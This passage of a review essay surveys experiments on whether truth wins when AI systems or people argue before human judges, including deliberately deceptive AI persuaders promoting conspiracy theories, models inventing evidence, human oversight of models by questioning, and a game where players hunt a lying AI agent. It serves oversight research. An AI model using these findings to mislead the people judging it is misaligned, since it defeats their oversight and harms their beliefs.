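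The forecasts make the comparison slightly less clear, because Claude did not know the outcomes and had to treat its best guess as the correct answer. A follow-up experiment replaced them with questions about finance and conspiracies and used another AI system, DeepSeek v3, as the persuader. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when truthful and lowered it by 17.5 points when deceptive, so it would have had to argue for the correct answer more than about 68% of the time to do more good than harm.

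### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Many of the quiz takers already knew the answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied people who had not made up their minds. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part. They then discussed the theory with an AI system that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so when the AI system argued for a theory, it was usually arguing for a false claim.

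The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. In the second experiment, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points and rose by 11.9. Neither experiment found a clear difference in size between the two effects. The standard safeguards made little difference because the model almost always followed the researchers' instructions.

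Large changes in belief were more common when the AI system argued for the truth, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI system argued against the conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. But people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them.

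People who had heard the case for a theory later had a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation, so the damage was reversible, at least immediately. But before the correction, the researchers told participants that the first AI system might have used false or fabricated information. A person misled in ordinary life may never get that warning, and the experiment can't show how well the second conversation would have worked without it.

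True claims did better when Costello and colleagues asked what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. After participants heard the case against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for a theory raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points, depending on the AI system. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe.

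### What the judge already knows

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested both people who were confident of their answers and people who were not. They wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a canoe floating in the pool and puts it in the water (it goes down). Students got only about half of the questions right.

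Each participant answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first four discussions, which gave the adviser a track record, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the experiment and the group. In the fifth discussion, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer.

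| Experiment | Judges | Adviser | Fifth question | Learned the right answer after each discussion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | The one they were least sure about, from either their right or their wrong answers | Yes |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | As in experiment 1 | No |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5, in conversation or through a one-line hint | Their most confident right answer | About half of them |
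| 4 | 263 adults | GPT-5 or another participant | A confident answer, right or wrong | Yes |

When people were unsure, true claims had no detectable advantage over false ones. On the fifth question of experiment 1, the AI adviser persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one. Accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Experiment 2 found no advantage on its fifth question either.

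The result was different in the first discussion, which concerned a question that people had answered confidently and took place before the adviser had a track record. Across experiments 1 and 2, advisers who disagreed with the participant persuaded them 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% of the time when arguing for a falsehood.

In experiment 4, people were also confident about the fifth question, and true answers again had an advantage. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. Averaged across human and GPT-5 advisers, accuracy on this question rose from 50% to 61%.

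Jones and colleagues then combined the AI conversations in which people could not tell from the adviser's record whether it was telling the truth. The truth advantage was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their original answer, but about 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of this difference came from people whose original answer was right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the adviser's estimated chance of talking them out of that answer fell from 82% to 60%. Among people whose original answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

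The main benefit was that confident people who were right became harder to mislead. This protection is limited, because people usually consult an expert about things they don't know. Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who said they had more experience in physics, logic or probability answered more accurately but were no better at resisting the adviser.

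### A conversation against a bare hint

In experiment 3, some people had a conversation with GPT-4.5, while others saw only the line "The correct answer is" followed by the answer being promoted. On the fifth question, everyone had first answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the promoted answer was always wrong. People changed their answer 42% of the time after the conversation, compared with 17% after seeing only the line.

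The hint contained no argument, so this comparison does not test conversation against written explanation. A paragraph giving GPT-4.5's reasons might have misled as many people as the conversation did. The result shows only that an assertion alone is much less persuasive than one with reasons and a chance to reply.

The results from the first four questions are some evidence that the reasons helped people recognise the truth. Among people who did not learn the right answers, advisers who disagreed with them in conversation persuaded them 81% of the time when the adviser's claim was true and 48% when it was false, a difference of 33 points. Hints showed no such advantage, succeeding 25% of the time when true and 32% when false.

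For the same reason, it is unknown whether that advantage needed a live exchange. Someone may read a good explanation of why the water level falls and see that it makes sense without asking anything. The timing is also puzzling, because true claims did barely better than false ones among these people in the first conversation of experiment 3 (65% against 59%), whereas the gap was already large in experiment 2.

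### Is the truth easier to defend?

Intuitively, questioning should favour the truth, because a false answer has to conflict with something, and a person who keeps asking about it should eventually reach a contradiction. Jones and colleagues found some conversations that went this way. One question was when a jar would be half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled in size every day and filled it on day 10. The answer is day 9, but many people say day 5. When the AI adviser had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, AI advisers gave up in 8% of conversations when they argued for a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 when they argued for the truth.

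Questioning did not cause all of these concessions, however, since about a fifth came in the adviser's first message. Concessions also depended on the question and the model, with none on 11 of the 30 questions and none from GPT-5 in 702 conversations. Some true answers, such as that the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, were harder to defend than the false alternative. A judge may mistake the strangeness of an answer for a flaw in the argument.

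Human advisers may find falsehoods harder to defend partly because they don't believe them. When they had to argue against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time when defending the truth and 26% when defending a falsehood. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a gap that could be chance. Advisers may therefore be more likely to mislead people when they believe the false answer themselves.

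AI systems seem to have less of this difficulty. In the quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers than when it argued for right ones. Its messages also contained more expressions of complete certainty, such as "absolutely", and persuaders who used more of these words tended to be more successful. Jones and colleagues found that an AI adviser that opened with flattery was more likely to succeed. Neither finding proves that the wording caused the persuasion, but a speaker who is wrong can express certainty and flatter as easily as one who is right.

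It is also hard to separate whether an answer is true from whether the AI system would have given it anyway. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could answer these questions correctly, so whenever they argued for a false answer, they were also arguing against their own. An AI system trained to believe something false might defend it as well as these models defended the truth.

On the whole, the evidence supports a weaker version of the intuitive argument. Questioning can expose a falsehood if the judge knows enough to recognise the contradiction. A firm and correct belief gives the judge something to compare the answers with, as the case file does in a police interview. A judge without one can ask just as many questions and still accept the false answer as readily as the true one.

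### Learning whom to trust

A judge who can't assess an argument might still learn from experience that a particular expert is unreliable. In experiment 3, people learned this only when they found out the right answer after each discussion. The table shows how often the AI adviser talked them out of a confident, correct answer on the fifth question.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
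|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time, though the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. With feedback, people did adjust, but those who had learned to rely on a good adviser were the most likely to follow it when it was finally wrong.

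The first two experiments, in which people were unsure about the fifth question, followed the same pattern. With feedback, the adviser persuaded people 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the three rates were 90%, 88% and 89%. People with no firm view usually gave in even after seeing the adviser make four mistakes in a row.

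Trust in the AI advisers was high from the start. In experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first discussion, compared with 50% for human advisers. A perfect record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. GPT-5 succeeded on the fifth question 90% of the time after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people gave human advisers less credit for being right because their explanations were often poor.

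People sometimes noticed that an adviser was unreliable but did not act on it. In experiment 2, they correctly said that the adviser with the perfect record had made fewer errors than the others, yet they followed all three equally often. Even people who received feedback could not tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

The quiz takers became more cautious. Their acceptance of Claude's false claims fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their acceptance of its true claims showed no clear decline. Liu and colleagues also found that after people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. These people may have been harder to persuade to begin with, but the same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference, so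 that is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

What people already knew may explain the difference between the two studies. Someone who is sure that Neil Armstrong landed on the moon can tell that Claude is lying as soon as it argues for Lassie. The quiz takers could answer 70% of their questions correctly without help, while the students in the other study did no better than guessing on theirs. Knowing a few answers could therefore help people judge how reliable the expert is, if the expert is about as reliable on those questions as on the rest.

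### Persuasiveness at the expense of accuracy

In all these experiments, researchers decided how often the speaker was right. Outside the laboratory, that depends partly on how developers train and instruct an AI system, and making a system more persuasive can make its claims less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims from the political conversations in their study, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the most persuasive instruction, to supply facts and evidence, made the most persuasive models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate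 claims was 12.5 points lower.

Selecting replies for their persuasive effect caused a smaller drop in the share of accurate claims, 2.2 points in openly available models, but training those models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without clearly changing how persuasive they were. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated that almost 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

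The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they took the number of claims into account, false ones added no persuasive benefit. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a side effect of producing so many claims. But since the judges didn't penalise it, training a model on their reactions would do little to make it accurate.

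In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The proportion of false claims it made when promoting a conspiracy theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its arguments for conspiracy theories now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0 points. GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points.

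Some of the remaining effect came from true facts that the model selected or arranged misleadingly. A judge who checked each fact separately would find little wrong, and might then trust the false conclusion more.

The fourth experiment allowed four later models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed instructions to promote a theory, and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 followed them in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to it. People in the same experiment readily believed the other three models, so the truth's large advantage with GPT-5.2 came from which side the model argued.

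## Pooling reasons among judges: group deliberation

Judges can also question one another. In group deliberation, several people discuss a question and nobody has to be an expert, though one member may have noticed something the others missed. Usually they all want the right answer, so experiments on groups can show whether people recognise a good argument when nobody is trying to mislead them. They can also show whether discussion achieves more than averaging people's separate opinions.

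### When one member has the answer

The best-known example is the selection task, a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to test it. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

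*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) describes a 1998 experiment in which Moshman and Geil had small groups discuss this puzzle. Between 70% and 80% of people solved it in groups, compared with 10% to 20% alone. Later studies found smaller but large gains, such as the rise from 9% to 50% that Maciejovsky and Budescu reported in 2007.

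The groups might have done well because members with the right answer had better arguments, or because they were more confident and the others gave way. To separate these explanations, Trouche and colleagues first removed the discussion. They gave 42 students short problems such as this one: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? (The answer is 5 cents, not 10.) Each student then read a printed argument by an earlier participant. Students who were wrong switched to the right answer in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for it, while none of the students who were right switched in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong answer.

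These arguments were static explanations, with no tone of voice and no words like "obviously", yet they moved people only towards the truth. This result is much better than in the experiments with AI advisers, where unsure people accepted false answers as readily as true ones. One reason may be that anyone can check the price of the ball by adding two numbers. Also, the arguments for wrong answers came from people who had made a mistake, and a skilled liar might have written more convincing ones.

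A second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell. After reading one argument for the right answer, 39% of the 166 people who had given this wrong answer changed their minds. The more confident half were no less likely to change than the rest. When the researchers altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, it misled only one of 26 people who had answered correctly.

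Trouche and colleagues then had groups of students discuss the puzzle about Linda. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. At least one member had already solved it in 11 of the 22 groups, and all 11 groups adopted that member's answer, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. In five groups, a single person convinced everybody else. (The researchers left out another group, which rejected the right answer because a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.)

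Discussion therefore convinced more people than a single written argument did, possibly because members could rephrase their reasons and answer objections. But the groups had to reach a consensus, so some members may have agreed without being convinced. When the students later worked alone on two new puzzles of the same kind, 39% solved both, well above 22% but well below 63%.

An experiment with 151 ten-year-olds compared discussion with an explanation from someone who knew the answer. Each child discussed two arithmetic problems in a group and heard the experimenter explain a third. The children then tried similar problems alone.

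| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved a similar problem after an explanation | 57% | 55% | 57% |
| Solved a similar problem after a discussion | 23% | 39% | 39% |
| Same, counting only groups in which someone had the right answer | 63% | 56% | 44% |

The experimenter's explanation worked better overall than discussion because many groups never found the answer. Children who came across the right answer in discussion did about as well as those who heard it from the experimenter, although the discussion count includes children who had found the answer themselves.

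### Why the truth sometimes loses

If one member of a group understands such a puzzle, the group usually adopts that member's answer, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". Laughlin and Ellis argued in 1986 that this depends on whether the answer is demonstrable. For an answer to be demonstrable, the members need to share the relevant concepts and have enough information. The member who is right must be able and willing to explain the answer, and the others must be able to recognise it as correct. The selection task resembles problems in NP, where an answer may be hard to find but is easy to check.

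The answer to Problem C in the children's experiment was harder to demonstrate. In the classic version, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but people often say $10 because he seems to lose $10 when he buys the horse back. Only eight of the 13 groups in which someone had the right answer settled on it, compared with 14 of 15 for the other two problems. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who understood the problem found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. Like Bob in the argument about prime factors, a person can know that an answer is wrong without being able to say where the reasoning fails.

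Confidence can also decide easier questions. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people simple mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident partner was right chose that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs in which the more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who alone have the right answer may not mention it if they feel unsure.

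### Facts that only one member knows

Some questions are hard for groups because no single member has enough information to answer them. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. Each person therefore knows two facts against the suspect and one in favour, so they would vote unanimously for guilt. If they pooled all five facts, the evidence would favour innocence three to two. Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile.

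Sharing every fact would solve the problem, but groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows. Part of the reason is probability. Suppose each person mentions each fact they know half of the time. An incriminating fact, which all three people know, will come up 87.5% of the time, but an exonerating fact, which only one of them knows, will come up 50% of the time. The discussion will then include more exonerating facts than incriminating ones only about 22% of the time.

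Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split among members than when every member had all of it. Larger groups typically talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on shared facts. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still chose the worse option most of the time when the experimenters gave all members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, so conflicting interests don't explain the failure.

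People may choose wrongly even after a complete exchange of facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion that contained every fact. The participants hardly ever solved the hidden profile, even though they faced no group pressure. People seem to give more weight to new facts that support the choice they already prefer.

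Repetition adds to the problem. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played people a recording about four applicants for a shared flat. Applicant D had six strengths and two weaknesses, while B had three of each. When listeners heard each fact once, they rated D at about 60 out of 100 and B at 46. When the speakers repeated B's strengths and D's weaknesses, the ratings were 55 for D and 56 for B. Listeners who were warned to ignore repetition still rated B higher, at 60 compared with 55 for D. The expert in the Pashkov session repeated the "disturbance" line, and a judge who recognises such a repetition may still give it extra weight.

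### Moving closer together without moving closer to the truth

On questions with numerical answers, averaging separate estimates removes much of the error without any discussion. If the right answer is 100 and three people guess 60, 90 and 180, their average is 110. If they then discuss the question and all settle on 110, two of them are much closer to the truth, but the average is no better. A study that measured only individual accuracy would therefore attribute to discussion an improvement that averaging alone could have produced.

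In a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues, students in Zurich estimated facts about Switzerland, such as population density, and revised their answers several times. When they could see other people's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

In a 2017 experiment, Becker and others found that a group's average estimate can improve when everyone has the same number of contacts. People with accurate estimates revised them less, so the others' estimates gradually moved towards theirs. When people could see only the estimate of one central person, the result depended on who that person was.

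Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue that ordinary discussion resembles the second arrangement, because a talkative or persuasive member can have far more influence than the rest. In their model, the group's average after discussion is

new average = *C*·*H* + (1 − *C*)·*L*

where *H* is the influential member's estimate, *L* is the average of the others' estimates and *C* is the influential member's share of the influence. Take five estimates of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 240, which average 100. If the person who said 50 has 30% of the influence instead of an equal 20%, the average falls to about 94. That is an improvement if the true answer is 75, but it makes things worse if the true answer is 150.

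If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the chance that discussion moves a group toward the truth depends on the share of members whose estimates lie on the same side of the average as the truth. Becker and colleagues call this share φ. With a true answer of 75, four of the five estimates are on the correct side, so φ is 0.8 and a randomly chosen talker will probably move the group in the right direction. With a true answer of 150, φ is 0.2. In their experiments, discussion helped or harmed accuracy depending on the initial estimates, whereas the effect of exchanging only numbers was more stable. A group can't calculate φ without knowing the answer. At most, it could look at φ on similar past questions.

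Navajas and colleagues (2018) found a way to benefit from discussion without letting one person sway the whole crowd. They asked thousands of people at a public event to estimate quantities, first alone and then in groups of five. The average from four groups was more accurate than the average from 20 independent people, or even 1,400, as WBGO (2018) reports. Estimates that the groups had not discussed did not improve. The groups never spoke to each other, so a mistake in one didn't spread to the others, and averaging could still cancel some of it out.

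When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory, they asked members how they had reached their answers. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* reports that members most often said they had shared arguments and reasoned together. People may not describe their own reasoning accurately, but later research used chatroom transcripts. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* explains that groups did better when they broke a question into parts. To estimate the goals scored at a football World Cup, for instance, a group might multiply the number of matches by the goals in a typical match. Researchers could quickly teach groups to do this, and the groups' performance improved.

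### Talking against exchanging numbers

Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to Tango*, tested whether talking adds anything to an exchange of estimates. They had 33 pairs of Israeli business students estimate statistics such as a family's monthly spending on food. The students first answered alone and then revised their answers after seeing their partner's. Next, each pair had to agree on a joint estimate. Half of the pairs could discuss it, while the others could only pass written numbers back and forth.

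The pairs who talked improved more, and did better than averaging their guesses would have. Splitting the pairs by their first guesses shows why. The true figure for food was 1,990 shekels. If two people guess 1,500 and 2,500, they are on opposite sides of the truth, and their average is close to it. If they guess 2,500 and 4,000, the average is worse than the better guess, so they need to work out whose guess is better. When both guesses were on the same side of the truth, only the pairs who talked improved clearly. They also kept their advantage when they answered alone again.

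Talking did not help when both partners had the same bias. Minson and colleagues asked 18 couples of competitive ballroom dancers to predict the marks that professional judges would give their waltz. The dancers expected an average of 50.6 out of 100 before discussing it with their partners and 51.4 afterward. The judges gave them an average of 29.5.

The last experiment in *Two to Tango* compared asking questions with giving reasons. Before discussing their estimates, some people wrote three questions about their partner's reasoning, and others wrote three reasons for their own estimates. Nobody answered the questions, but those who asked them still moved further towards their partner's view and gained more accuracy than those who gave reasons. This helped because the partner was honest and about equally well informed. With a deceptive expert, the same openness could make a judge easier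 to mislead, much as merely hearing a speaker questioned makes people trust that speaker more.

The timing of discussion also matters. In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018) found that when partners made independent estimates first, discussion beat averaging on questions where a guess could be wildly wrong, because partners caught each other's largest errors. On questions with a limited range of answers, such as percentages, it was about as good as averaging. Discussion did much worse on both kinds of question when partners talked before making their own estimates, because they considered too narrow a range of answers. Minson and Mueller point out that people outside the laboratory often talk first.

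On questions where nobody can prove an answer, members often have little to go on except each other's confidence. Silver, Mellers and Tetlock found in 2021 that groups were more likely to benefit from discussion, and gave more accurate final answers, when their more confident members were also the more accurate ones. Practice may help. *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* reports that people judged their own competence better after discussing unrelated problems with a group. Giving more weight to the answers of those who considered themselves competent then worked at least as well as taking a simple average, though normally it does worse.

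The evidence therefore favours discussion over averaging when a member can demonstrate the answer, when some estimates may be wildly wrong, or when confidence is a good guide to accuracy. In all three cases, members should write down their own answers first. If there are enough people, dividing them into several small groups and averaging the results is also safer than holding one large meeting. When the members share a bias, neither discussion nor averaging will correct it, and the group needs outside information.

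AI systems can also mediate a discussion, but researchers have found it easier to measure agreement than accuracy. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a group might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the questions were about political views and had no correct answers, so the experiment could not show whether the groups had become better informed. Carro and colleagues measured the accuracy of panels of people judging AI debates and found that weighted voting gave the best results.

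## Human judges who question one AI system

People who consult an AI system alone have no fellow judges, but they can question the system. Bowman and colleagues tested this in 2022, in the first trial of their sandwiching design, using a language model that often made mistakes. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions and could chat with the model as much as they liked.

Some of the questions came from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each story question, enough time to search the story but not to read it.

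| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, reasoning step by step | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who chatted with the model beat both the model alone and people without help. Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examination was part of the reason. Participants reported asking for separate facts and definitions before asking the whole question. Some asked the model whether each option was true or false, restarting the chat each time, to see whether its answers agreed. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

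The results come from only four people for each type of question, after the researchers removed the best performer from each group of five for doing better alone than the model did. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which people overseeing a more capable AI system could not do. On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, which was more than their accuracy justified. Nobody read the model's answer and reasoning without also questioning it, so the experiment can't show how much the questioning contributed.

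### Do longer conversations lead to wrong answers?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these conversations and found that, on the exam questions, participants sent more messages before a wrong answer (5.60 on average) than before a right one (4.52). This doesn't fit the cross-examination account well. With each extra message, the odds of a right answer were 7% lower (odds ratio 0.93). For someone with the average accuracy of 75.4%, that is a drop of about 1.4 percentage points per message. The pattern was stronger in a second set of conversations, with 3.61 messages before right answers and 5.80 before wrong ones. On the story questions, conversation length made no difference.

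These figures don't prove that asking the AI more questions made people less accurate. People probably ask more when the question they have to answer is hard, and they get more of the hard ones wrong anyway. Suppose someone gets 90% of easy questions right after three messages and 50% of hard ones right after seven, but would have got only 40% of the hard ones right without the extra messages. The longer conversations would have lower accuracy even though the extra messages helped.

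The reanalysis did not adjust for the difficulty of the questions. Since the participants all answered the same questions, researchers could do so by comparing long and short conversations about a single question. Even then, a person who already knew the answer would tend to stop sooner. Randomly assigning the number of messages would be a better test.

Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the original success, that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. A rough calculation shows that this could account for the result. If people guess at random when they don't know, a score of 57.2% on four-option questions means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they had accepted the model's answer on the rest, and it had been right on 57.2% of those, they would have scored about 76%, close to their actual score of 75.4%.

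The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the others. Both assumptions are optimistic. The calculation gives 72% for the story questions, a little below the actual 76.8%. Checking quotations against the story may explain the difference, but so may the model's better answers when it reasons step by step.

If this explanation is right, the gain depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't, and it will shrink as models improve. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments is consistent with this. People and AI systems together usually beat either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse where the AI was better.

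### A model that knows more than its judges

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants were unlikely to know the answers. They recruited 192 people and gave each of them four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. Participants knew it was usually but not always right. They answered each question alone, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and then answered again, typically spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers also taught them the strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

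Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%. People would have done better to accept everything it said.

The judges had some ability to spot GPT-3.5's mistakes. Each judge faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have been right on about 82% of the other questions. They therefore accepted the model's original answer about 82% of the time when it was right and 62.5% of the time when it was wrong, a truth advantage of roughly 20 points.

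Part of this advantage came from GPT-3.5 itself, which switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation in 20 of the 72 cases. In another 12, the questioning made little difference; for example, one participant seems to have entered the opposite of the answer they meant. In the remaining 40, participants caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself or worked out the answer by approaching it in several ways. Skilful questioning therefore overcame about one in five of the model's mistakes (40 of 192). A more capable model might contradict itself less often, and a deceptive one could deliberately avoid doing so.

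Two biases could explain why people accepted so many of the wrong answers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A judge who expects the model to be right may show both by adopting its answer and then asking questions meant to confirm it.

To counter this, the researchers had half the participants first read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each option. These participants moved about a third less towards the model's original answer (measured in log-odds), and they were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for people who went straight to the conversation, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis of the model's mistakes in advance,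 so that analysis needs repeating.

Reading both arguments also made people's probability estimates less accurate on average, with a mean squared error of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the other group. This is probably because the other group trusted the model more and the model was usually right.

The aid that made people less deferential was a fixed text they read before the live exchange began. The experiment doesn't show what the live exchange added, because no group was given only GPT-3.5's answer to read. In their consultancy experiments, Khan and colleagues compared live questioning with finished transcripts and found little difference.

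Offering money didn't help either. Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 answered other questions at least ten percentage points more accurately after reading their conversations and imitating their way of questioning. They did no better than the rest, and nobody earned the bonus. The best result was 84.9%, from a participant who had unusually long conversations. This may show that making a model reconsider improves its answers, but luck could also explain much of it, since it was the best of 192 attempts, each scored on only 72 questions.

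### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

The judges in that experiment had nothing to check GPT-3.5's claims against. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues replaced the conversation with a fixed written answer from GPT-4 and let people search the web, but not use other AI systems. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of research per question. The questions covered much the same subjects as before, and GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Participants gave a probability for each option before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after their research.

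Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. These didn't help. People with the questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%. Specialists who reviewed the questions thought only about 40% were likely to be useful.

Research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. This was true even in the second wave of the study, when participants earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer.

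One question shows how this could happen. The task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in one word, "klaku" or "krixa". GPT-4 explained the whole sentence, including the opening words for "at the funeral", which were the same in both options. Someone who looked up those words would find that GPT-4 had translated them correctly and might trust its conclusion more, even though they don't help decide which option is better. Looking up "krixa" would be more useful, because a Lojban dictionary defines it as crying out, yelling or howling.

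Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. But some questions may have misled anyone who researched them, whether or not they had seen GPT-4's answer. Another ten people researched the questions without an AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored only 50.0% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to settle the matter. Comparing a larger group of this kind with the others on only the questions GPT-4 got wrong could show how much harm came from seeing its answer first.

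### Finding the deceptive agent

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made mistakes in these studies but weren't trying to mislead anyone. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) describe a game in which the player has to find a liar. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI agents, both running on GPT-4.1, about an incident such as an offensive email sent from an official account. One agent was guilty and allowed to lie, and the other had to tell the truth. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one to shut down. Neither agent saw the other's conversation.

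Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. That is slightly better than chance and close to the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging human liars. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of questions. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Accuracy was highest in games that ended after six questions, but there were only 36 of these. Players decided when to stop, and unsure players might have asked more questions, so these figures have the same weakness as the reanalysis of message counts.

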